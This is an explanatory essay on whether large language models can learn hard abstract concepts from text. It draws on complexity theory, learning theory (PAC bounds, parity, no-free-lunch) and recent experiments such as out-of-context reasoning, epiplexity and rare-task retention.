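# Can training on large amounts of text teach a machine a hard concept? Search space, computational limits and the evidence

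## What does it mean to learn a hard concept from text?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from human writing, such as web pages, books, encyclopedias and computer code. In the longest stage of their training, they guess the next piece of a text, trillions of times over. Researchers disagree about whether this can teach a model difficult abstract ideas, the kind that took mathematicians and scientists centuries to find. Some think it can, given enough text and computing power. Others think there are so many candidate ideas that searching through them would take too much computation, no matter how much text the model learns from. The debate draws on learning theory, complexity theory (the study of how much work a problem takes) and, increasingly, experiments.

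### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). In a simplified example from that standard textbook, the model is given the phrase "so long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and predicts again. Real models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives a probability for the whole passage. A next-token predictor therefore amounts to a probability distribution over whole texts, which is how the computer scientist Lance Fortnow treats it on his blog, Computational Complexity (2026).

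The loss, which is the penalty for a prediction, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the training text continues with "all", which the model gave a probability of 0.44, the loss is 1.18 bits. If it continues with "that", which the model gave a probability of 0.08, the loss is 3.64 bits. The loss is zero only if the model gave the actual next word a probability of 1.

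A neural network computes the probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. For each parameter, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. In gradient descent, the training program moves each parameter a small step in that direction, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. The method makes small improvements to the current network rather than comparing finished theories, so it has very little to guide it toward an idea that brings no benefit until it is complete.

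Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Jurafsky and Martin also give the usual recipe for using more compute, which is to increase model size and the amount of text each roughly with the square root of compute. With a hundred times the compute, the model would be about ten times larger and trained on about ten times as much text.

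This first and largest stage is called pretraining. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions, and in some of them (reinforcement learning) a program scores the model's attempts and makes the better ones more likely. But most of the model's knowledge comes from pretraining. To fill the gap in "The square root of 4 is ...", a network needs either the stored fact or some way to calculate it, and the loss is the same either way.

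### Three ways to have the primes

A hard concept is a rule or idea that can be stated briefly once known and applies to unlimited cases, but is difficult to find from examples. The best way to judge whether a person or machine has learned one is to test whether they can apply it to new cases, combine it with other ideas and identify cases where it fails. This test does not address whether machines are conscious or understand anything in a philosophical sense.

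Knowing what a prime number is can mean having a list of primes, knowing the definition, or being able to test a number that has never come up before. A list of the primes up to 97 is correct for that range but doesn't cover 101. Someone who knows the definition, a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, may still call 91 prime because it looks like one. Someone who can test new numbers would divide 91 by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and find that it equals 7 × 13.

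The difference between learning a concept and learning examples of it shows most clearly where a pattern breaks. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. A learner that had absorbed only those forty cases would have strong reason to trust the formula. But at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who understands what a prime number is can detect this failure, and can even predict it, because 40² + 40 + 41 equals 40 × 41 + 41, which is divisible by 41.

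Language models learn from web text that contains many lists of primes, definitions of primes and worked divisions, so a model that recites the definition has given very little evidence that it has learned the concept. Asking it whether large numbers that appear on no web page are prime is a better test.

### Hard to find, hard to carry out, or not there

"Hard" covers several different troubles, and a concept can have one without the others.

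A rule can be hard to find from examples even if it is easy to apply. Suppose a lamp is controlled by an unknown subset of 100 switches. Moving any connected switch flips the lamp on or off, and the other switches do nothing. The lamp is then on exactly when an odd number of the connected switches are up, which is called the parity rule. A child could apply this rule once told which switches are connected, but watching the lamp gives almost no hint of which they are, because a guess that is right about all the switches but one predicts the lamp no better than a coin flip.

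A rule can also be hard to carry out once known. Anyone who has learned about primes knows what it means to factor a number into primes, and dividing by every smaller number will always do it. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* entry notes that there are some numbers of about 400 digits that nobody could expect to factor with any combination of present machines and methods. Testing whether a number is prime is much easier, and Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a provably fast method in 2004.

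A concept can also be missing from the corpus, the text used for training, because nobody had written it down when the collection ended. It may still follow from what the corpus contains, in which case learning it is closer to discovery than to reading.

### Polynomial, exponential, NP-hard

Complexity theory measures a method by how its number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n, such as the number of digits or switches. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if each unit added to n multiplies the number of steps, as in 2ⁿ, where one more switch doubles the number of possible wirings.

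| n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ steps at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

At n = 10, n³ and 2ⁿ are almost equal. At n = 100, the exponential method needs about 35,000 times as many steps as the training run of Llama 3.1 405B, and adding ten more switches would multiply that by about a thousand. Faster computers barely help with this kind of growth. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* entry, Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that such difficulty is a property of the function itself, just as uncomputability is.

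A problem is intractable if it is solvable in principle but every method takes more than polynomial time. Treating polynomial time as feasible is a convention that works well in practice, although an algorithm that took n⁵⁰ steps would be hopeless too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, very few known polynomial-time problems still have enormous constants or exponents after people have worked on them.

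The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly (in polynomial time). One example is deciding whether a round trip through a list of cities can stay within a given distance budget. A proposed route can be checked by adding up the distances, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (the conjecture is written P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

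NP-hardness is also about the worst case. Delivery firms plan decent routes every morning, even though finding the best route is NP-hard. Worst-case results about learning likewise leave the average case open, as Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. Human writing is one particular body of data, so a theorem about the hardest possible data may not apply to it.

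### Four obstacles

If a model fails to pick up a hard concept from text, at least four different things could have gone wrong.

1. There is too little information in the text. Several rules fit everything in the corpus, and no learner, however powerful, could tell which is right.
2. The search is too costly. The text does single out the rule, but finding it takes more steps than anyone can afford.
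3. The model is too weak. No setting of its parameters carries the rule out, or none does so within the fixed amount of calculation that the network performs for each token.
4. The model predicts well without the concept. Stored cases and rules of thumb bring the loss down far enough, and nothing in training pushes further.

The parity rule shows why it is useful to keep these separate. *The subset parity learning problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that about 2n random observations are enough to determine the rule, so 200 would do for the 100 switches. A student who knows some linear algebra can then recover the wiring in polynomial time. A small neural network can represent the finished rule, but the post argues that standard gradient-based training will not find it in polynomial time. On this argument, the obstacle is the search by small improvements, so a larger network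 would not help. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, makes the broader claim that the ceiling on progress in machine learning depends less on model size than on whether a task is learnable at all. Zhao argues that computer code is learnable because it gives dense feedback that a machine can verify.

Prediction without the concept is the easiest of the four to miss because it looks like success from outside. The blogger Beren (2026) explains in *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* that a model learns only as much of the structure of its data as the training objective requires, so if a narrow part of that structure is enough, it doesn't learn the rest. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, in its chapter *The future of AI*, takes a harsher view and describes language models as collections of millions of small text-processing programs that are good for reuse but can't handle anything really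 new. Experiments can test whether that is right by planting a known concept behind the data and then looking for it in the model.

Others have divided the field differently. Guerzhoy, for example, sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of computational limit they invoke and finds that a surprising number are ultimately about learnability.

### Two intuitions that pull apart

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the case for optimism in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a model can predict the next token well only if it has grasped "the underlying reality" behind the text. What people write depends on what they know, so a model that matched their writing in every case would have to match their knowledge.

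The fullest version of the argument is in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. It describes what a model learns as its loss falls. A random guesser needs 8 bits per character. Learning letter frequencies brings that down to about 5, and learning spelling to between 3 and 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains become tiny and what remains is hard to learn. Getting "he" and "she" right after a woman's name saves less than 0.02 bits per character, and keeping track of who in a story is dead saves far less than that. Human readers reach about 0.7. On this view, a model has to learn causation, logic and abstraction to save the last fractions of a bit, because it has already learned everything easier. A network could probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a procedure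 for addition takes up, but the internet contains many more sums than that, so at some point learning the procedure takes less space than memorising them.

This argument describes what perfect prediction would require, but, as Gwern recognised, it doesn't show that training gets anywhere near it. Getting there might need more text than exists. A reply on LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, makes the same objection and asks for some idea of when a model comes close enough. In *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience*, Beren (2025) argues that even the best prediction need not be true. The best prediction after "5 + 4 =" is the correct answer, but the likeliest continuation of "Here is my proof of the Riemann hypothesis", a famous unproved conjecture about the primes, is a bad proof. Both optimists, Sutskever and Gwern, have since become more guarded. Wegner reports that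 Sutskever now compares the models to a student who has over-practised for a single contest, and Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, discusses a recent essay in which Gwern tries to explain why language models still lack flexible, human-like intelligence.

The pessimistic intuition starts from the number of alternatives. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild teaches a course that treats all learning as a search through a space of possible systems, guided by experience, and he traces the worry back to Plato's *Meno*: how can you look for something if you don't yet know what it is? Jerry Fodor turned the puzzle into an argument that nobody can learn a genuinely new concept at all. Computer science supplies the arithmetic. Suppose that an idea, in some ideal notation, takes only 100 bits to write down, about as much as a dozen typed characters. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of that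 length, which is the bottom row of the table, and interesting ideas are surely longer. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues went further and claimed a proof that learning human-level intelligence from data is intractable, a claim that Guerzhoy disputes. (Not every claim of impossibility is about search. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that no model we can build captures the behaviour of complex systems such as human beings, whatever the size of the search space.)

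The weakness of this argument is that it assumes a learner tries ideas one by one. Gradient descent doesn't do that, and neither did the Greeks who discovered prime numbers. Even an enormous space can be easy to search if nearly right answers score better than answers that are far off. In the example of the lamp and its switches, nearly right answers score no better.

Both intuitions could be correct. Predicting all human writing perfectly may require the concept of a prime, but training may still stall long before that point, leaving a network that has only memorized the primes up to a few thousand and guesses for larger numbers.

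## Does text contain enough information to fix a hard concept?

Whether human writing contains enough information to identify a hard concept depends partly on the reader. A page can fully determine the answer to a question and still not help a reader who can't do the calculation.

### A page of primes and their products

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, argued that a model that learns to predict human writing can become more capable than the writers. He imagined a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its two factors. Whoever made the page picked two primes and multiplied them, but a model reading from left to right gets the product first and has to predict the factors.

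Suppose a line of text is "391, 17, 23". The writer only had to multiply 17 by 23. A predictor given only 391 can factor it by trying 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, which all fail, and then 17, which gives 23. If the smaller factor always comes first, 391 determines the rest of the line, so a predictor that can factor has zero loss on those numbers.

A predictor that can't factor has to guess. If the page uses three-digit primes, there are 143 candidates, and guessing evenly among them gives a loss of about 7 bits. With 200-digit primes, the loss is about 655 bits. The large product still determines its factors as completely as 391 does, so the page contains all the information needed to find them. The predictor lacks the computation to do so, and much of modern cryptography depends on nobody being able to factor such products.

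Yudkowsky didn't expect any GPT model to succeed with large primes. His point was that predicting a particular text can take more intelligence than writing it. Another of his examples is the results section of a scientific paper, which the authors could write because they had run the experiment, while a predictor has to anticipate what they found. This example differs from the primes in an important way. A product always determines its factors, but earlier papers may not determine how an experiment comes out, and then even a perfect reasoner can only give odds. (Researchers can test how far earlier writing does determine later discoveries by training models only on old text.)

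A commenter under the post agreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion but not his reasoning. As with Gwern's argument, the difficulty of the task doesn't show what training will produce. The commenter pointed out that people also try to predict lottery numbers and fail. A system with limited resources will use them where each unit reduces its errors most. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the idea that learning from human text can't take a model past human ability, and I think the prime list does refute it.

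### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that no amount of calculation can recover meaning from text alone. They take meaning to be the link between an expression and what a speaker wants to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself.

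The octopus handles small talk well. But one day A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus has no idea what a rope or a coconut is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. Later, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller think listening longer would make no difference, because the messages contain only words, not the things the words stand for.

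Bender and Koller make the same argument about computer code. A model that had read all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, but had never seen what any of them does with an input, would have no basis for working out what a program returns. Colleagues objected that this code includes unit tests, in which programmers write down the result a piece of code should give. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner might get the meaning of Java from unit tests, provided its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

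### What a learner can recover from equalities

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines mathematically how much meaning a learner could recover from unlimited unit tests. Its idealised learner can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context and always gets a true answer. A line of Python such as "assert x == 3" provides one such answer. Ordinary sentences provide similar information, since people tend to write things they believe are true.

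The learner has to turn each expression into a code. It succeeds if, for any two expressions in any context where both make sense, their codes are enough to tell whether the expressions have the same value.

Whether a learner can recover meaning from text depends on whether expressions keep the same value everywhere. In a language of simple sums, "2+6" is 8 wherever it occurs. Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if all its expressions keep their value in this way, and they prove that a learner can always recover the meaning of such a language. To encode "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals "2+6". The first match is "8". The first match for "3+5" is also "8", so the two sums get the same code. The procedure always finishes because the list eventually reaches the expression being encoded.

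It can be extremely slow, though. No shorter string of digits and plus signs has the same value as a ten-digit number, so the learner would ask more than two billion questions before making any progress. The theorem guarantees only that the number of questions is finite.

Most languages are not strongly transparent. The variable "x" stands for different things in different programs, and "she" refers to different people in different stories. Merrill and colleagues built a family of small Python programs that contain a hidden number M. One program prints whether a number n is less than M, and another prints "True". The learner has to work out when the two print the same thing.

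Suppose the learner has tried values of n up to 1,000 and the outputs have always matched. M could be infinite, and the outputs will always match, or it could be 1,001, and they will stop matching at the next number. However many tests the learner makes, some finite M just above the largest n fits all of them, so no procedure can recover the meaning for every possible M. But if the learner knew in advance that M was at most a million, it could find M with about 20 tests by halving the range each time.

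This impossibility result assumes that the learner can ask anything and always gets true answers, which is more help than text provides. It also requires the learner to make no mistakes in any context, however remote, a standard nobody applies to people. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder than their model, since its meaning also depends on the outside world, but they don't claim to have proved anything about it. They also leave open what happens if a learner only has to be approximately or probably right.

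The difficulty also has little to do with the machine's lack of eyes and hands, because a human programmer with the same thousand test results couldn't rule out 1,001 either. Similarly, the formula n² + n + 41 gives forty primes in a row, but that doesn't guarantee the next value is prime.

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested the effect of transparency on real networks. The researchers trained language models only on expressions in a strongly transparent logical language, without giving them the values. The models could consistently evaluate and compare the expressions. When the researchers removed only the transparency, the models had difficulty. This result matches the theorem about which languages are easy, although the networks don't list billions of strings.

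### Betting on the simplest theory

A person who sees a thousand matching outputs will usually guess that they always match, because that is the simplest explanation. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, thinks that the octopus could likewise consider all possible theories of life above the water and choose the simplest one that explains the messages. He compares it to early astronomers, who watched lights move across the sky without knowing what moved them. Copernicus's first models fitted the observations less well than the best Earth-centred ones, which added circles upon circles to match the data, but his simpler idea turned out to be the better starting point. Unlike the astronomers, the octopus can't influence what it observes, and Guerzhoy accepts that this may affect how quickly it finds the right theory.

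The octopus might even have a few clues to start from. Guerzhoy asks his students how it could use the tides, which it can feel, to work out which words refer to tides. He also asks whether an octopus that shares no observations with the islanders could use mathematical constants such as π in the same way.

Preferring simple theories is an inductive bias, a preference among rules that a learner has before it sees any data. Guerzhoy thinks that Bender and Koller paid too little attention to inductive bias, and that this explains why one of their predictions failed. They had asked GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to continue the words "Three plus five equals". In five attempts it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Small networks have since learned to add whole numbers.

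I find the octopus argument much more convincing for coconuts than for primes. The octopus never comes across a coconut, but the numeral 391 itself appears on the cable, and a learner can manipulate its digits using rules that are also in the text. For a hard concept of this kind, the text contains almost everything that matters.

Still, some theories are equally simple and predict the same messages, so simplicity can't distinguish between them. If the octopus swapped left and right throughout its picture of the islands, nearly all the conversation would fit just as well. Considering all possible theories is also the kind of search that pessimists think would take more computation than anyone has.

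### A fact spread over many documents

Often no single document contains a whole fact. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can assemble one from scattered pieces. They took pretrained language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and trained them further on short documents. In one experiment, the documents gave only the distances between known cities and a city identified by a code. They then asked the model which city it was, without including the distances in the question or letting the model write out its reasoning.

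No single document contains enough information to locate the unnamed city, but three together do. The city is Paris, which is about 5,800 km from New York and so lies on a circle of that radius around New York. Its distance from Tokyo, about 9,700 km, gives a second circle, which crosses the first at only two points. Its distance from Cairo, about 3,200 km, identifies which of those points is the city.

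The model could name the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it. In further experiments, models that had seen only single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models that had seen only input-output pairs could write down the function connecting them. However, the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated structures.

Many of these results may have a simple explanation. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that the additional training often amounts to adding one fixed set of numbers to the network's internal activity, which pushes the model toward a concept it already has. This fits the Paris result, because GPT-4 had already read about Paris many times, and picking one city out of about four thousand takes only about 12 bits. The experiments therefore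 show that a model can combine evidence from separate documents to select a familiar concept, but they are much weaker evidence that it can build an unfamiliar one in the same way.

### Information for a learner with limited compute

The prime list and the octopus suggest that the amount of information in a text depends on what the reader can do with it. The standard theory of information, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, doesn't account for the reader's abilities. It treats the factors of a 400-digit number as adding no information to the number itself, because a reader with unlimited time could calculate them.

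*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. It starts by describing data with a two-part code. The first part is a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data. The second part is the information still needed to reconstruct the actual data given the program, and its length is the program's loss in bits. A longer program is worthwhile only if it shortens the second part by more than the length it adds.

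Now suppose that the program has to run within a time limit T. Among the programs that do, let P* be the one with the smallest total length:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, X is the data, and E means the average over the data the source might produce. The length of P*, called the epiplexity of the data (short for "epistemic complexity"), measures the structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The second term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that learner.

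A million fair coin flips have almost no epiplexity and a million bits of entropy, since no program can do better than calling every sequence equally likely. A million alternating zeros and ones have very little of either. The more interesting case is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random key into a long string that only looks random. If it stretches 256 bits into a million, Shannon's theory counts 256 bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to polynomial time faces nearly a million bits of apparent randomness and finds almost no structure. (The proof takes for granted that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe.)

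They use the measure to resolve three apparent paradoxes. According to the standard theory, a fixed calculation can't add information to its input. But AlphaZero, a DeepMind program given only the rules of chess, learned to play better than any person by playing against itself, and what it learned fills megabytes. A reader with unlimited time could work all of that out from the rules, so the calculation added information only for readers with limited time.

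The order of the data can matter, although the standard theory also implies that it doesn't. If each line gives two primes and then their product, a predictor can get the product by multiplying, but if the product comes first, the predictor has to factor it. Finzi and colleagues tested the effect of order on a large collection of chess games. They trained one set of models on the moves followed by the final position, and another on the final position followed by the moves. The second order was harder to predict, but with enough compute the models learned more structure from it. With little compute there was no difference, probably because the models learned only surface patterns.

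The remaining paradox concerns the idea that a model can't learn more than is contained in the process that produced its data. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules turn cells on a grid on and off, and recognisable objects emerge that move and collide. These objects appear nowhere in the rules. A reader with unlimited time can just run the rules, but one with limited time does better to learn about the objects.

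One experiment shows how much depends on the calculation. It used rows of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1, and a rule that updates every cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to identify one. For each of three rules, the experiment trained language models on 100 million tokens of examples to predict what a random starting row would look like after 48 updates.

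| Rule | What happens to a cell at each update | How the loss changed | Randomness | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | It becomes the opposite of its left neighbour | Fell quickly, then levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | It becomes 1 if either the left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell and its right neighbour is, but not both | Made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | It flips if at least one neighbour is 1 | Kept falling slowly with more compute | Medium | High |

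Under rule 15, the final row is just the starting row shifted by 48 places, so there is very little to learn. Under rule 30, the starting row determines the final row just as fully, but the models did no better than guessing. Long training helped only with rule 54. Yet by Shannon's measure, given the starting row, the final row contains no new information under any of the three rules.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training runs. Their simplest method takes the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 2 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the model has absorbed about 1.5 million bits. This rough estimate is typically several times larger than the one from their more rigorous method, but the two usually rank datasets similarly.

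The definition is an incomplete guide to hard concepts because it limits the time needed to run the finished program but not the time needed to find it. For the lamp with 100 switches, a program with the correct wiring written into it needs only about 100 extra bits and runs almost instantly, so the wiring counts as structure in the data even if gradient descent would never discover it. Estimates from training runs don't have this problem, because they count only what a network learned. Finzi and colleagues also mention that one could restrict the definition to programs that a given training method can reach. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

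### Concepts that come up too rarely

A model may never retain a concept that is well within its abilities, even when the text contains plenty of evidence for it, because that evidence is spread too thinly. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that small models can fail this way even with unlimited data.

They begin with the usual formula for how loss depends on the number of parameters N and the amount of data D:

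L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A and B are constants. With unlimited data, the last term disappears but the middle one remains. Huang and colleagues put α at about 0.46, so even with unlimited data, a model with a tenth of the parameters would have nearly three times as much avoidable loss. They acknowledge that the formula may not hold with that much data, so they use it only as motivation.

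To find out what the small model misses, they studied a simple network that learns a mixture of tasks. Each task consists of features, some more important than others, and a network of width N has room for N features. They proved that the best network keeps the features with the highest utility, which is a feature's importance multiplied by how often its task comes up.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that within each task the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying frequency by importance gives the common task's first five features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. The most important feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05, which puts it fifth overall. A network of width 4 therefore learns only the top four features, all from the common task, and nothing about the rare one. More data in the same proportions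 doesn't change the ranking. In experiments with 32 tasks, training for up to ten times as long brought no further improvement.

The small network could have learned the rare task if it had been trained on that task alone. When the tasks are trained together, it learns a little from each example of the rare task, but updates from the common tasks overwrite this before the next example arrives. A larger network has room to learn the common tasks well. Once it has, they produce only weak updates, so what it learns about the rare task lasts long enough to accumulate.

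Huang and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real language models. They trained openly available OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. Into this text they inserted examples of two artificial tasks at controlled rates, ranging from about a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. One task was addition on a number circle, like adding hours on a clock. The other used 100 arbitrary tokens with a hidden order, and the model had to tell how two of them compared. Specifying that order takes about 525 bits, and the 5,000 training examples determine nearly all of it, so a lack of information can't explain a failure.

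The larger models learned tasks from much less frequent examples than the smaller ones did. They also gave correct answers for pairs they had never seen, so they hadn't just memorised the examples. When the same number of examples came in clumps with long gaps between them, the models learned less. In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates from ordinary text barely changed what the model had learned about the comparison task, whereas in the 20-million-parameter model they often interfered with it.

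These runs used a limited amount of data, so the claim about unlimited data depends on the theory and the simple network. Huang and colleagues also didn't test the largest current models, or small models trained for far longer than usual. But if they are right, the total number of examples in a corpus is a poor guide to whether a model will learn a concept from them. Worked factorisations might appear a million times on the web and still make up too small a share of it for a small model to retain them. Raising their share of the training data may then be cheaper than building a larger model.

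## How large is the space of candidate ideas, and does its size settle the question?

A corpus can contain plenty of evidence for a concept and still leave a learner with an enormous number of candidate rules. That number has little effect on how many examples the learner needs, but a large effect on how long it takes to try the candidates one by one.

### Why a few thousand examples are enough

Suppose a learner has a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is correct. It sees m examples drawn independently at random from one source and keeps any rule that fits them all.

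Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new cases from that source. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is smaller than e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them fits every example is below |H| × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

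With this many examples, any rule that fits them all has an error of at most ε, except with probability δ. The result goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. There are 64²⁰ possible programs of 20 symbols from an alphabet of 64, which is 2¹²⁰ or about 1.3 × 10³⁶, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 83.2. If ε and δ are both 0.01, the learner needs (83.2 + 4.6) / 0.01 examples, or about 8,800. Adding one more symbol multiplies the number of candidates by 64 but adds only 416 examples.

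The guarantee covers only new cases from the same source, so it doesn't extend to 100-digit numbers if the learner saw only three-digit ones. A learner can also have a low error rate without having learned the concept. About one in 230 numbers with 100 digits is prime, so the rule "no number is prime" is wrong for less than half a percent of them.

### Trying every program

The simplest way to find a rule that fits the examples is shortest-first enumeration. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The learner tries all strings of one symbol, then all strings of two, and so on. It skips strings that aren't valid programs, runs the others on the examples and rejects each one at its first wrong answer. The learner doesn't have to know in advance how long the right program is. For a program of 20 symbols, not knowing the length raises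 the number of examples needed only from about 8,800 to about 9,400.

The running time is another matter, even for a computer that could test 10¹⁸ programs a second.

| Program length | Candidates | Examples needed | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 symbols | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 4,600 | about a second |
| 20 symbols | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 8,800 | 4 × 10¹⁰ years |
| 30 symbols | 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ | 12,900 | 5 × 10²⁸ years |

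The middle row is about three times the age of the universe, for a program shorter than most lines of code.

Some programs also never stop, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Singhal and colleagues give every program the same time limit, which would reject a correct program that ran too slowly. Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, avoids choosing a limit. In round k, it runs each program of ℓ bits for 2^(k−ℓ) steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's time and each new round doubles it. If some program of ℓ bits produces a solution and checks it in t steps, the search finds that solution after roughly 2^ℓ × t steps in total.

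For any particular program, 2^ℓ is a constant, so Levin search is as fast as the best possible method for a problem, up to a constant factor. But if the best method takes 120 bits to write down, the constant is 2¹²⁰.

The search-space argument rests mainly on the gap between the last two columns of the table. A few thousand examples are enough to single out the rule, but searching for it would take more computation than anyone has.

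### The same count would rule out all machine learning

This argument would also rule out things that training has already done. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B with 16 bits for each parameter, so a network of that design has about 2^(6.5 trillion) possible settings, a number with about two trillion digits. Almost all of them produce gibberish. Someone who tried settings at random would never find one that writes a grammatical paragraph, but training found one in about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

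A large space therefore doesn't put a concept out of reach unless nothing guides the search. The success of language models doesn't show that every concept is within reach either, because fluent writing tolerates small errors. A poem with a weak line is still a poem, and readers disagree about what counts as one. Testing for primes is less forgiving, since a slightly wrong test can misclassify 91, which is 7 × 13, as prime.

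### When nearly right answers score better

Suppose someone hides a string of 20 symbols from the same alphabet of 64 and, after each guess, reveals how many symbols are in the right place. A guesser who changes one position at a time needs fewer than 1,300 guesses. If the only answer is "right" or "wrong", the space is the same size, but finding the string takes about 2¹¹⁹ guesses on average.

Searching through program text is usually like the second game, since one wrong symbol often stops a program from running. Training a neural network is more like the first, since even a tiny improvement lowers the loss. Working out which way gradient descent should move all 405 billion parameters also takes little compute, only about twice as much as the prediction itself. The rule of thumb for training compute counts six operations per parameter per token, of which two go into the prediction and four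 into finding these directions.

Ordinary language suits this method well because each early stage Gwern described, such as learning letter frequencies or spelling, lowers the loss on its own.

Some rules, such as the lamp with its hidden switches, offer no such steps. Singhal and colleagues trained a network with 75 million parameters on 100,000 strings of 100 bits. The label of each string depended on whether ten hidden positions held an odd number of ones. The network learned to label nearly all of its training strings correctly but got only 50.7% of new strings right, about the same as random guessing.

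A short program that fitted all 100,000 strings would almost certainly be right on more than 99% of new ones, by the bound above. The network has no such guarantee because it can represent far more than short programs. At 16 bits per parameter, it has so many possible settings that the formula requires about 83 billion examples to bring the error down to 1%.

### No learner can do without a preference

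By that count, large networks should hardly ever generalise, but they often do. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay on Gwern's website, describes intelligence as enough compute applied to a search over programs, but still lists among the unsolved puzzles why networks generalise at all when they can so easily memorise their training data. At least part of the answer has to be inductive bias. Many settings fit the same data, and training reaches some kinds of settings much more readily than others.

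A learner with no inductive bias would learn nothing about new cases. For example, a lamp's three switches have eight possible combined settings. The lamp can be on or off in each setting, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for when it is on. After a learner has seen six settings, four rules still fit, because the lamp could be on or off in each of the other two. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it gets both right under one rule, one right under two rules and neither right under the last. Averaged over the four rules, it gets half right, the same as by guessing.

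The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, generalises this example. No learner does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen when performance is averaged over all possible rules.

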